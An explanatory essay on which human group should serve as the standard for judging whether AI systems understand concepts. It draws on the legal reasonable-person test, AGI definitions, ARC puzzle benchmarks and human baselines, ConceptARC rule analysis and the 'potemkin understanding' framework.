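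The law also uses an imaginary person to decide how people should behave. A jury may decide whether someone was negligent by asking whether he took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) describes a long dispute over whether this person is average or ideal. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that the general welfare requires "a certain average of conduct", and many scholars have taken him to mean the statistical average. Justice Stephen Breyer mocked the idea of a statistical average in a 2004 case about a seventeen-year-old, writing that nobody should pretend the boy was "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree".

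Critics of using average people as the standard also point out that they sometimes behave badly. Average people can also be wrong about facts. If most adults believed that antibiotics cure every rash, a machine could share their mistake and still match the average.

Tobia tested how ordinary people use the word "reasonable". In three experiments, he compared their estimates of what is average, ideal and reasonable across a range of legal questions. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean estimates were seventeen weeks for the average, seven for the ideal and ten for the reasonable delay. For the time a shop allows for refunds, they were four, six and five weeks. The reasonable figure also fell between the average and the ideal for lawyers' fees, loan interest and the number of loud events a year at a football field in a residential area. The average and the ideal together predicted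 judgments of reasonableness better than either did alone.

These figures do not give a formula, since five weeks is halfway between four and six, but ten weeks is 70% of the way from the average delay to the ideal one. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, still favours an intermediate standard, and argues that the evidence counts against treating ordinary reasonableness as a cost-benefit calculation or a demanding moral test. Other researchers dispute the mixed account. The experiments also concerned delays and fees, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would call a reasonable amount to know. If the pattern carries over to knowledge, a reasonable person knows somewhat more than the average adult. This is in tension with Clark's account, on which people may take for granted only what nearly everyone knows. "What a reasonable person would know"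 can mean either what it is safe to assume people know or what they ought to have learned.

People also disagree about how much the reasonable person should resemble the person on trial. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person*, gave people eleven fictional cases, including one about a woman who shot her violent husband while he was attacking her. One group of 50 chose which of fifteen features of each defendant a reasonable person in the same situation would share, and kept 59% of them. Another group of 50 chose which features would be different, and changed only 6%. Of those changes, 95% were to what the defendant did. People were most likely to keep features that seemed normal.

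This exercise is hard to repeat for a chatbot. A reasonable person in the chatbot's situation would have read millions of pages about skin without ever seeing or touching skin, and nobody clearly knows what to expect from such a person. This is a reason to start from the expectations of the people who will rely on the chatbot, which researchers can at least measure.

### Asking a model what people mean

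Some lawyers now want to use language models to find out what ordinary people think. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a US appeals court considered whether an insurance policy for landscaping covered a man who had installed a trampoline at ground level. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He suggested that judges might consult such models alongside dictionaries, partly because the models learn from a vast amount of ordinary writing.

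Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, goes further and proposes using models to simulate the judgments of reasonable people. Surveys are slow and expensive, so judges have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what laypeople think. With a cheap simulation, a judge could learn that her intuition is unusual, a litigant without much money could test an argument on a simulated jury, and regulators could check whether the public will understand a document. A judge could still depart from the lay view, but she would have to justify doing so.

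Simulated people would be useful here if they answered as real people do. The only way to find out is to ask both the same questions, and agreement on old questions supports trusting the model only on similar new ones. A single answer can also hide disagreement. If 55% of people would call the trampoline landscaping and 45% would not, a judge should know that, and a chatbot's confident paragraph may not show it.

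Hartmann's experiment suggests another problem. He told everyone to treat "they" as plural when it referred back to words like "everyone". Many of the people seem to have ignored this and chosen the category for references to nobody in particular, which fitted the general definition better. Models tended to follow the instructions even where the instructions were inconsistent. That is convenient for applying an expert's categories to a thousand comments. But a researcher studying how people use a word needs to know when people depart from the instructions, and the answers of a model that follows the wording of the question won't show this.

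Using simulated people to decide how much a machine should know would also be circular, because one model's picture of ordinary knowledge would set the pass mark for another. This matters less to judges than to anyone testing machines, who must involve real people at some stage.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to name a reference group for AI, chooses a fairly demanding one. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, from reading to reaction speed, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's model from 2025, scored 57%.

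The ability closest to understanding everyday concepts is general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as knowledge that is familiar to most well-educated people or important enough that most have come across it. Some of their sample questions are very easy, such as what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete. Others ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of the Guardian Council in Iran and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many graduates would fail at least one of these. They may have come across the shapes of molecules at school and forgotten them in the decades since.

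It is hard for any single person to know everything that most educated people know. Suppose a test has 50 questions, each of which 90% of educated adults can answer, and suppose that knowing one answer makes a person no more likely to know another. A typical adult will get 45 right. The chance of getting all 50 right is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in two hundred. Real knowledge comes in clusters, so the true figure would be higher, but most well-educated adults would still fail to get full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they do not want to measure machines against the combined knowledge of all educated people. However, a score of 100% on their scale requires solving all the tasks, and this brings some of that combined standard back in.

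The total score also covers much more than concepts. GPT-4 got 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge and GPT-5 got 9, but both got none for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises this one for specifying its reference group precisely. It concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not pass because they do not match the adult in every area. That requirement is reasonable for defining general intelligence, but a person with severe amnesia can understand what a rash is, so a machine that fails the whole test may still pass the part that matters for RASH.

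*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using any human as the standard. It argues that human cognition is not meaningfully general, that the well-educated adult is an unnecessarily narrow model, and that how fast a system adapts to new tasks would be a better measure. This objection has some force against a definition of general intelligence, but it is weaker for particular concepts. A system that learns quickly may not yet know what people mean by HAIKU, and it is hard to define that knowledge without referring to people.

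In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that earlier work, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lacks robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving people the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The people tested should be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Researchers would then report what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms on each of ten mental faculties.

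This standard compares a machine with real people instead of requiring perfection. A machine at the median does at least as well as half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile does at least as well as almost everyone in it. Someone still has to choose the sample, and this one excludes adults who left school early, even if they understand a concept such as "rash" well. Burnell and colleagues leave them out because, they argue, many real situations require knowledge that people usually develop through formal education. That argument is more convincing for calculus than for most everyday concepts.

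### Who takes the test

A reference group that sounds suitable can turn out to be a poor one. Hartmann hoped to get linguists by recruiting some online workers who said they had skills in English language, but they averaged 68.5%, slightly less than workers who had claimed no such skills. He suspects that the recruitment website's category did not make clear what he meant by expertise. It would have been very misleading to report only that his best model beat "English-language experts" by 26 points.

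The opposite mistake is to compare models with a composite of different people's best answers. *SEER* (2025), a test of whether models can find the words in a text that reveal an emotion, had three online workers annotate each example. Many models did better than the average worker. Hardly any did better than the "best human", but this was whichever worker had done best on each example, so it could be a different person each time. The comparison shows that at least one worker usually found the right words, but not that any one person could have beaten the models across the whole test.

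Even a fair comparison can mislead if the answer key is unreliable. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 models that represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and people ranked fourth overall. The models' results differed significantly from people's on 14 of 26 tasks, often where the data's human labellers disagreed. In such cases a model may look superhuman because it has learned the quirks of the labels.

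The people who write the answer key, and so decide which answers are right, are a second reference group. Hartmann wrote his own key, and a colleague's independent labels agreed with it closely. But he revised his categories after seeing how people handled "everyone". Counting the disputed answers as correct raised the average for a selected group of annotators only from 78.5% to 79.7%, so his main result stands. On a concept like FAIRNESS, where experts disagree much more, who writes the key could easily matter more than who takes the test.

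Publishing details about the human comparison group would prevent some of these mistakes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or to explain why there was no human comparison. Readers can then see which group was chosen, although reporting these details doesn't settle which group is the right one.

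### A therapist and a psychiatrist

Perhaps the right group depends on what the system is for. Chen and colleagues consider an AI therapist that talks to patients about their anxiety and, more controversially, an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs for it. They use these cases to show that people who agree on all the facts about a system may still disagree about whether to deploy it, because they have different accounts of understanding. They also say that the most useful account depends on the goals of the system and of the people it affects. The cases suggest an argument that the psychiatrist has to meet a higher standard, though Chen and colleagues do not claim this.

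The argument is about how much harm mistakes do. A system might recognise anxiety correctly nine times out of ten. If it only suggests a breathing exercise, the tenth person loses a few minutes. If it prescribes medication, the tenth person may take a drug for months while an overactive thyroid, which can cause similar symptoms, goes untreated. It seems right to compare the system with a sensible friend in the first case and with a psychiatrist in the second.

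However, part of this difference comes from what the two systems have to understand rather than how well they have to understand it. The prescriber needs to know about doses, interactions and other illnesses that look like anxiety. The therapist needs to grasp what a patient means when he says that he is fine but would rather not go home on Sunday. A psychiatrist who is excellent at the first task may be mediocre at the second. Anyone raising the threshold for ANXIETY should therefore first check whether they have also changed what the system has to understand.

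After that correction, the standard still depends partly on purpose. Both systems have to recognise anxiety, but an error rate that is tolerable in one is dangerous in the other. Stokhof makes a similar point about calculus, where the amount and even the type of understanding people need depends on what they want to do. Wu and colleagues note that many courts make a similar adjustment to the reasonable person standard for professional experience, so they can judge a surgeon against other surgeons.

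### The case for one fixed standard

There are good reasons not to let the threshold depend on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master tasks that people once thought required human intelligence. A threshold that depends on purpose makes such shifts easy, because a sceptic can always choose a use too demanding for the machine, and a company can always choose one that it can handle. A fixed standard also lets people compare this year's model with last year's.

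Lawyers similarly argue that judging everyone against the same reasonable person makes decisions more predictable and protects against prejudice. Holmes accepted that this would be hard on people born with less intelligence or prudence than the law expects, but he thought that was their misfortune. Laypeople seem somewhat sympathetic to a general standard. In Wu and colleagues' study, agreement with using a generic reasonable person averaged 68 out of 100, compared with 55 for one who shared a demographic feature of the defendant, such as age or sex, and 52 for one who shared a personality trait or preference.

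A deeper objection is that understanding seems to be a fact about the machine. Suppose a hospital uses a system to chat with anxious patients in the morning and to prescribe for them in the afternoon. It would be strange to say that the same, unchanged system understands anxiety in the morning but not in the afternoon.

The comparison with "tall" makes this seem much less strange. A girl can be tall for her school class but not for a basketball team, though her height is the same in both. Researchers could likewise keep the measurement fixed and let the threshold vary. They could report how a system does on ANXIETY compared with ordinary adults, therapists and psychiatrists who took the same test. The hospital could then require it to match ordinary adults for one job and psychiatrists for the other. The hospital should choose the group and the pass mark before it sees any results, so that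 neither the sceptic nor the company can change them afterwards.

But people often say that a machine understands rashes without mentioning a purpose. Listeners will then assume it knows what they would expect a person to know, which on Clark's account is whatever members of their community take for granted in each other. If a chatbot knows less than that, its developer should not say that it understands rashes without qualifying the claim. A developer whose chatbot matches dermatologists will have to say so, because listeners would not guess it from the word "understands".

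## Can a test rely only on knowledge that everyone shares?

Choosing between dermatologists, graduates and average adults would matter less if a test needed only knowledge that all of them have. A designer could try to build such a test by excluding whatever people learn at school, at work or from their culture. If enough remained for a demanding test, researchers could compare a machine with people in general, without first choosing a group.

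The best-known attempt is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

### Chollet's case for leaving out acquired knowledge

Chollet wanted to measure intelligence rather than the understanding of any particular concept. He defines it as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Suppose two people learn a card game, and one starts winning after an hour while the other takes a week. The first seems to learn faster, but she may have already known a nearly identical game. Similarly, a developer can get a high score by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited examples, and the score is then weak evidence of how the system would handle other tasks.

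Measuring everything that a person and a machine already know would be impractical, so Chollet proposes tests that assume only a short, explicit list of knowledge that people have from birth. The tests should not rely on language, learned symbols such as arrows, acquired concepts such as "cat", or games such as chess that some people have practised. He complains that ordinary intelligence tests assume a lot of prior knowledge without listing it.

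His own list comes from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, which holds that human thinking builds on a few basic systems present very early in life:

- **Objects.** Things hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents.** Some things have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Number.** People can compare, add, subtract and sort small quantities. ARC uses none much above ten.
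- **Space.** This covers distance, direction, symmetry, and being inside or outside something.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest to solve these puzzles, claims that children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four and that all humans share it. But in 2019 Chollet wrote that the exact nature of innate knowledge was an open problem and that it was unclear whether ARC captured it correctly. Psychologists have also revised the list. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about solving ARC puzzles, Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler described four systems and considered a fifth for social reasoning, and later work lists six.

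### A puzzle made of coloured shapes

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and then draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every cell correct.

Suppose the first pair starts with a black grid containing, from top to bottom, a red bar of two cells, a blue square of four and a green bar of three. In the "after" grid, only the blue square remains. The second pair starts with, from top to bottom, one yellow cell, a red shape of five cells, a blue square of four and a green bar of two. Only the red shape and the blue square remain. The new grid contains, from top to bottom, a blue rectangle of six cells, one red cell, a green bar of two and a yellow corner of three.

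One natural rule is "remove the top and bottom shapes", which would delete the blue rectangle and the yellow corner. To find it, a solver has to see touching cells of one colour as a single object, notice which objects are above which, and ignore the colours, none of which requires English or schooling.

But "remove the two smallest shapes" also fits both pairs. On the new grid, it would delete the red cell and the green bar, which the first rule keeps. Core knowledge covers both size and position, so it cannot determine which rule is right. A third pair in which the top shape is the largest would exclude this second rule, but some more complicated rule will always fit every pair. The designer therefore has to rely on solvers to prefer simple rules, which Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) identify as a further assumption behind ARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations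 of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. In practice, the right answer is the one that follows from the rule people find natural, so even a puzzle without words depends on a human standard.

### How many people can solve the puzzles?

Ordinary people solve fewer of the puzzles than one might expect if everyone had the necessary knowledge. Two early testers scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave each puzzle to about ten people recruited online. Of the puzzles, 98.8% were solved by at least one person, but Beger and colleagues cite an average score of 64% on the public evaluation set.

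ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 paid volunteers, who succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts at individual test grids. They kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. For those puzzles, the success rate was 66% by test grid, or 75% when they aggregated the results by puzzle.

Participants' performance on the puzzles had no clear relationship to their occupation, mathematical background or programming skill. This supports the claim that the puzzles do not depend on specialised training. However, most sessions took place in San Diego, so the finding is weak evidence about people who never went to school or have never seen puzzles like these.

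ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and watches what changes. Nobody explains the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that the games never use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first attempt.

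This is the basis for the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. Individual people succeed much less often. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the 25 public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of fourteen finished another. The foundation says that its hidden games are significantly harder. "Humans can solve every game" is therefore true of a group whose members succeed on different games, like the composite "best human" in SEER.

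The people who failed did not necessarily lack core knowledge. The puzzles also require memory, persistence and skill at guessing rules, which vary from person to person, and someone who knows what an object is can still run out of time. So the designers of a test that requires no schooling must still choose a threshold.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation ranks the people who completed a level by how many actions they took and uses the one in the middle. If that person took h actions and the machine took a, the machine's score for the level is

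(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A machine that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The ranking leaves out everyone who never finished the level, so 100% means matching a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than matching a typical player.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Machines have improved quickly on these tests. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the test or contest that produced each score below. Chollet and colleagues report the two results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports the winning score in the 2025 contest.

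| Version | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | Preview of o3 | 88% | About $20,000 of computing per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 as released | 3% | Medium reasoning effort |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | Limited computing |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | One short prompt for all models, no tools supplied |
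| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the difference between the last two rows. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

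Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers have criticised the higher score because it relied on a proprietary harness that rival developers cannot use. That is a good reason to prefer 62.7% when comparing Astra with other models, but it matters less when comparing Astra with people. The higher score may be fairer for that comparison, because players at the test centre could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without having to write it down. OpenAI had already complained in July that the official harness held its models back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing histories tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though this was the company's own measurement.

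Some harnesses contain human help. Before the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation's paper concludes that such harnesses can contain strategies for particular games, which do not transfer to new ones. Storing a model's own reasoning seems different, because it does not tell the model how to play.

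### What a near-perfect score shows

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that machines can work out unfamiliar rules from a few clues, at least in games of this kind. Astra also wrote down how the games worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. If understanding something means having a model of it, this is encouraging but indirect evidence that Astra understood the games.

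The comparison may not be fair by Chollet's standard. In 2019 he said that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. A language model is trained on far more text than any person has read, presumably including many descriptions of puzzles and games. Taking words out of a puzzle removes the need for outside knowledge, but a solver who has such knowledge can still use it.

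Practice is probably a bigger problem. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving ARC puzzles, matched colours to the right number codes ("Green (3)") although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It also believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer require models to adapt much to anything new. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which should make practice less useful, but outsiders cannot easily rule practice out. Some of the human players had presumably also had practice from years of playing video games.

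The foundation does not claim that Astra's score proves general intelligence. According to Live Science, the foundation says its games are closed and fully predictable, unlike the real world.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A score on ARC does not show which concepts a solver has used. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) tried to test this with easier puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as INSIDE AND OUTSIDE or SAME AND DIFFERENT. Each concept had 30 test grids that varied the shapes, colours and rules. Someone who grasps "inside" should be able to apply it in all 30. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people got 91% right, the best program from an earlier contest 52%, and GPT-4 25%.

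The gap in accuracy did not last. In 2025, Beger and colleagues, a team that includes Mitchell, gave the same puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With the grids written out as numbers, o3 got up to 77% right on its first attempt, compared with 73% for people on theirs. The original study's figure of 91% for people counted correct answers within three attempts.

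The team also asked each model to state its rule in words. Human judges then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit at all. They did the same with rules that people had written for the original study. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

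In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead sorted the rarest colours by their code numbers and returned the second, which happened to be the right answer. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, as with the coloured shapes described earlier. Claude found that rule. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour code and removed the first two, which fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The codes are arbitrary labels, and the puzzle would be the same if red were 7 instead of 2.

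Two things limit the comparison with people. People saw coloured pictures while the models saw numbers, and nobody has tested whether people who saw only numbers would take the same shortcuts. The judges also could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of these rules were unintended, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

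A model may not have used its stated rule to find its answer, although the answers matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team checked. When the team ran 48 test grids three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category across all three runs in only about 55% of cases. A model that uses a shortcut once might therefore find the intended rule on the next try, so one bad rule does not show that it lacks the concept.

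Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures and could run code, it got only 29% right but stated the intended rule for 40%, so it often found the rule without drawing the correct answer.

Testing each puzzle with more grids makes a lucky shortcut more likely to be noticed. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested only open-weight models, and the best got 63% of the grids right. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Requiring all ten is a severe test, because a solver who understood every rule but had a 10% chance of slipping on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The best model's score also ranged from 83% on CENTER to 33% on COUNT, so its overall score would be a poor guide to whether it understood either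 concept.

### What about rashes and haiku?

One objection is that core knowledge covers very few of the concepts people care about. No ARC puzzle involves RASH, HAIKU or FAIRNESS, and Chollet's rules exclude even CAT, so a machine could score 100% on every version of ARC without knowing that rashes itch. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on his paper, also notes that ARC covers only part of core knowledge. For example, the original puzzles do not involve the passage of time, so agents and their goals play little role in them.

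A low score can be just as misleading. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved longstanding open problems in mathematics when it was scoring badly on ARC-AGI-3. It would have been wrong to infer from that score that the model could not handle difficult mathematical concepts.

Defenders of ARC can reply that it isolates the ability to form concepts. If a system can learn a new rule from three examples, perhaps it could learn HAIKU from three poems, and we wouldn't need to test every concept separately. Chollet similarly argued that a system that solved ARC as well as people do would readily understand human demonstrations and could perform a wide range of tasks. He pointed out that people's scores on similar tests predict how well they do on other mental tasks. But he called his claims "highly speculative" and admitted that nobody had established what ARC scores predict. As with the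 bar exam, a correlation found in people may not hold for machines.

The reply is partly right, because unfamiliar puzzles test learning better than a quiz about haiku, whose answers a system could have memorised. But a system that could learn HAIKU quickly may still not know what people mean by it. Quick learning also depends on what the learner already knows. A clever person may need only five minutes to learn what a haiku is, because other people have taught her about lines, syllables and poems. Someone learning RASH needs to know something about skin and illness. Chollet deliberately left such knowledge out, and how much of it everyone shares is a separate question.

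His approach is most useful for concepts such as INSIDE, ABOVE and SAME, which a designer can reasonably expect any adult to have. Even for these, researchers need to vary the examples and check the rule behind the answers. A hospital testing whether its chatbot understands rashes will still have to decide whose knowledge of rashes to use as the standard.

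## Can a machine pass a human exam without understanding?

The hospital could give its chatbot the exam that trainee dermatologists take. The exam covers a tiny fraction of the rashes a doctor may see, but it works well enough for trainees because someone who misunderstands rashes will nearly always get some questions wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reasoning can fail for language models, which may misunderstand a concept in ways that no examiner has had to guard against.

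### Why a few questions are enough for people

People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single poem exposes the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues make this idea precise. Let X be all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of "haiku" and poems that might be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function

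f: X → {0, 1}

which gives a string 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. They assume that exactly one interpretation is correct, which is easier to accept for HAIKU than for FAIRNESS, and call it f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have.

A keystone set S is a set of strings that only a person with the correct interpretation would judge entirely correctly:

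if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The keystone set must also be minimal, so that if any string were removed, a person with some misconception could judge all the remaining strings correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it judges every string in a keystone set correctly but its interpretation f differs from the correct interpretation f*. Each string it gets wrong is a potemkin, named after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

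Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. But the hospital needs to know how the model will do with patients, whose cases don't come from that source. People infer from a language model's exam scores that it understands a concept, though they don't conclude that a program understands vision because it reads X-rays well. Mancoridis and colleagues think the inference about language models is justified only if the models have no potemkins.

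### A machine that counts words

The poem "Rain on the tin roof, / the cat has taken my chair / and won't give it back" is a haiku because its lines have five, seven and five syllables. If "my chair" becomes "my old chair", the middle line has eight syllables and the poem is no longer a haiku.

Suppose people misunderstand HAIKU in only two ways. Some expect 5-8-5 syllables, and others accept any poem with three short lines. Suppose also that a machine knows the correct definition but counts words instead of syllables when it judges a poem. The original poem has five, six and five words, and the longer one has five, seven and five.

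| Interpretation | "Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | Original poem | Poem with "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who accepts any three short lines | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine that counts words | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The definition of a haiku is a keystone set by itself, because everyone who misunderstands haiku rejects it. The machine accepts the definition but then gets both poems wrong.

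The poem with "old" is also a keystone set, since only a person with the correct interpretation rejects it. The machine fails this question. Either question would give the same result for people, but the choice determines whether the machine passes. So even if human exams are unsafe for machines in general, some may be much safer than others.

Real models sometimes behave like the word-counter. In a ConceptARC puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom. Beger and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 drew an imaginary box around each colour and chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its box. The shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one, so this rule fitted the examples and would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids. It would fail if the top shape were a thin, hollow frame.

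### When is a human exam valid for a machine?

The main formal result is that keystone sets are a valid test of language models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models can interpret concepts in exactly the ways that people can. This condition is stricter than necessary, since it would be enough for F_l to be contained in F_h. For example, if models made only the 5-8-5 mistake while some people made the other one, F_l would not equal F_h, but the exam would still identify every model that misunderstood.

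A human exam is valid for a machine as long as its questions catch every misinterpretation the machine could have, including those no person would have. For example, a machine that thought a haiku must have exactly seventeen letters would reject the correct definition and fail. In their abstract, Mancoridis and colleagues write that human exams are valid only if models' misunderstandings mirror human ones. Their result supports this condition as sufficient, but not as necessary.

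"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also infers that a single model with potemkin understanding shows that keystone sets are invalid for language models. This is true but almost trivial, because the paper defines F_l to cover any possible language model. Somebody could train a model to recite perfect definitions and get everything else wrong, so we don't need an experiment to prove that no exam consisting only of definitions is valid for every model. To judge one chatbot, the hospital needs to know how often similar systems go wrong after passing.

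The definition is also very demanding, because f equals f* only if f is right about every string in X. A poet who miscounts the syllables of one poem in ten thousand does not have the correct interpretation by this standard. If she belongs in F_h, then the definition of a haiku is not a keystone for people either, because she knows the definition and still gets a poem wrong. If she is left out because a slip is not a misunderstanding, which seems natural, then a machine's slips should not count as potemkins, and researchers have to separate them from its misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues do not separate the two in their experiments, and count every wrong answer that follows a correct definition as a potemkin.

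### Thirty-two concepts

For their benchmark, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model to define each concept and graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models got 211 (94.2%) right.

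The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classify.** The model says whether an example is a true instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generate.** The model produces an instance that meets certain constraints, such as a haiku about friendship that contains the word "shield".
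- **Edit.** The model changes an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is based on the share of these questions that a model gets wrong for concepts it has defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

The classification score of 0.55 is twice the models' actual error rate of 27.5%, so they answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate because someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, and doubling makes a score of 1 equivalent to guessing. They did not double the other two figures, so the models got 60% of those tasks right. Doubling is a reasonable way to show how close a score is to guesswork, but it makes classification look like the models' weakest skill when their raw accuracy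 was highest there.

The main table in the proceedings version of the paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55, and the detailed table in the appendix also gives 0.55.

The overall rates hide large differences between the three subjects. The next table shows the published results with the doubling undone, averaged across the seven models.

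| Accuracy after a correct definition | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 73% | 60% | 66% |
| Game theory | 79% | 29% | 58% |
| Psychological biases | 65% | 84% | 71% |

On psychological biases, the models wrote good examples 84% of the time but were poor at sorting Reddit posts. A system that misunderstood a bias would be unlikely to write good examples of it so often. A simpler explanation is that the posts are ambiguous. In one, a nineteen-year-old worries because his girlfriend is secretive and guards her phone. Three psychologists had to decide whether he was showing naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people are more selfish than oneself. The majority label for each post counted as correct, so a model that agreed with an outvoted psychologist was marked wrong.

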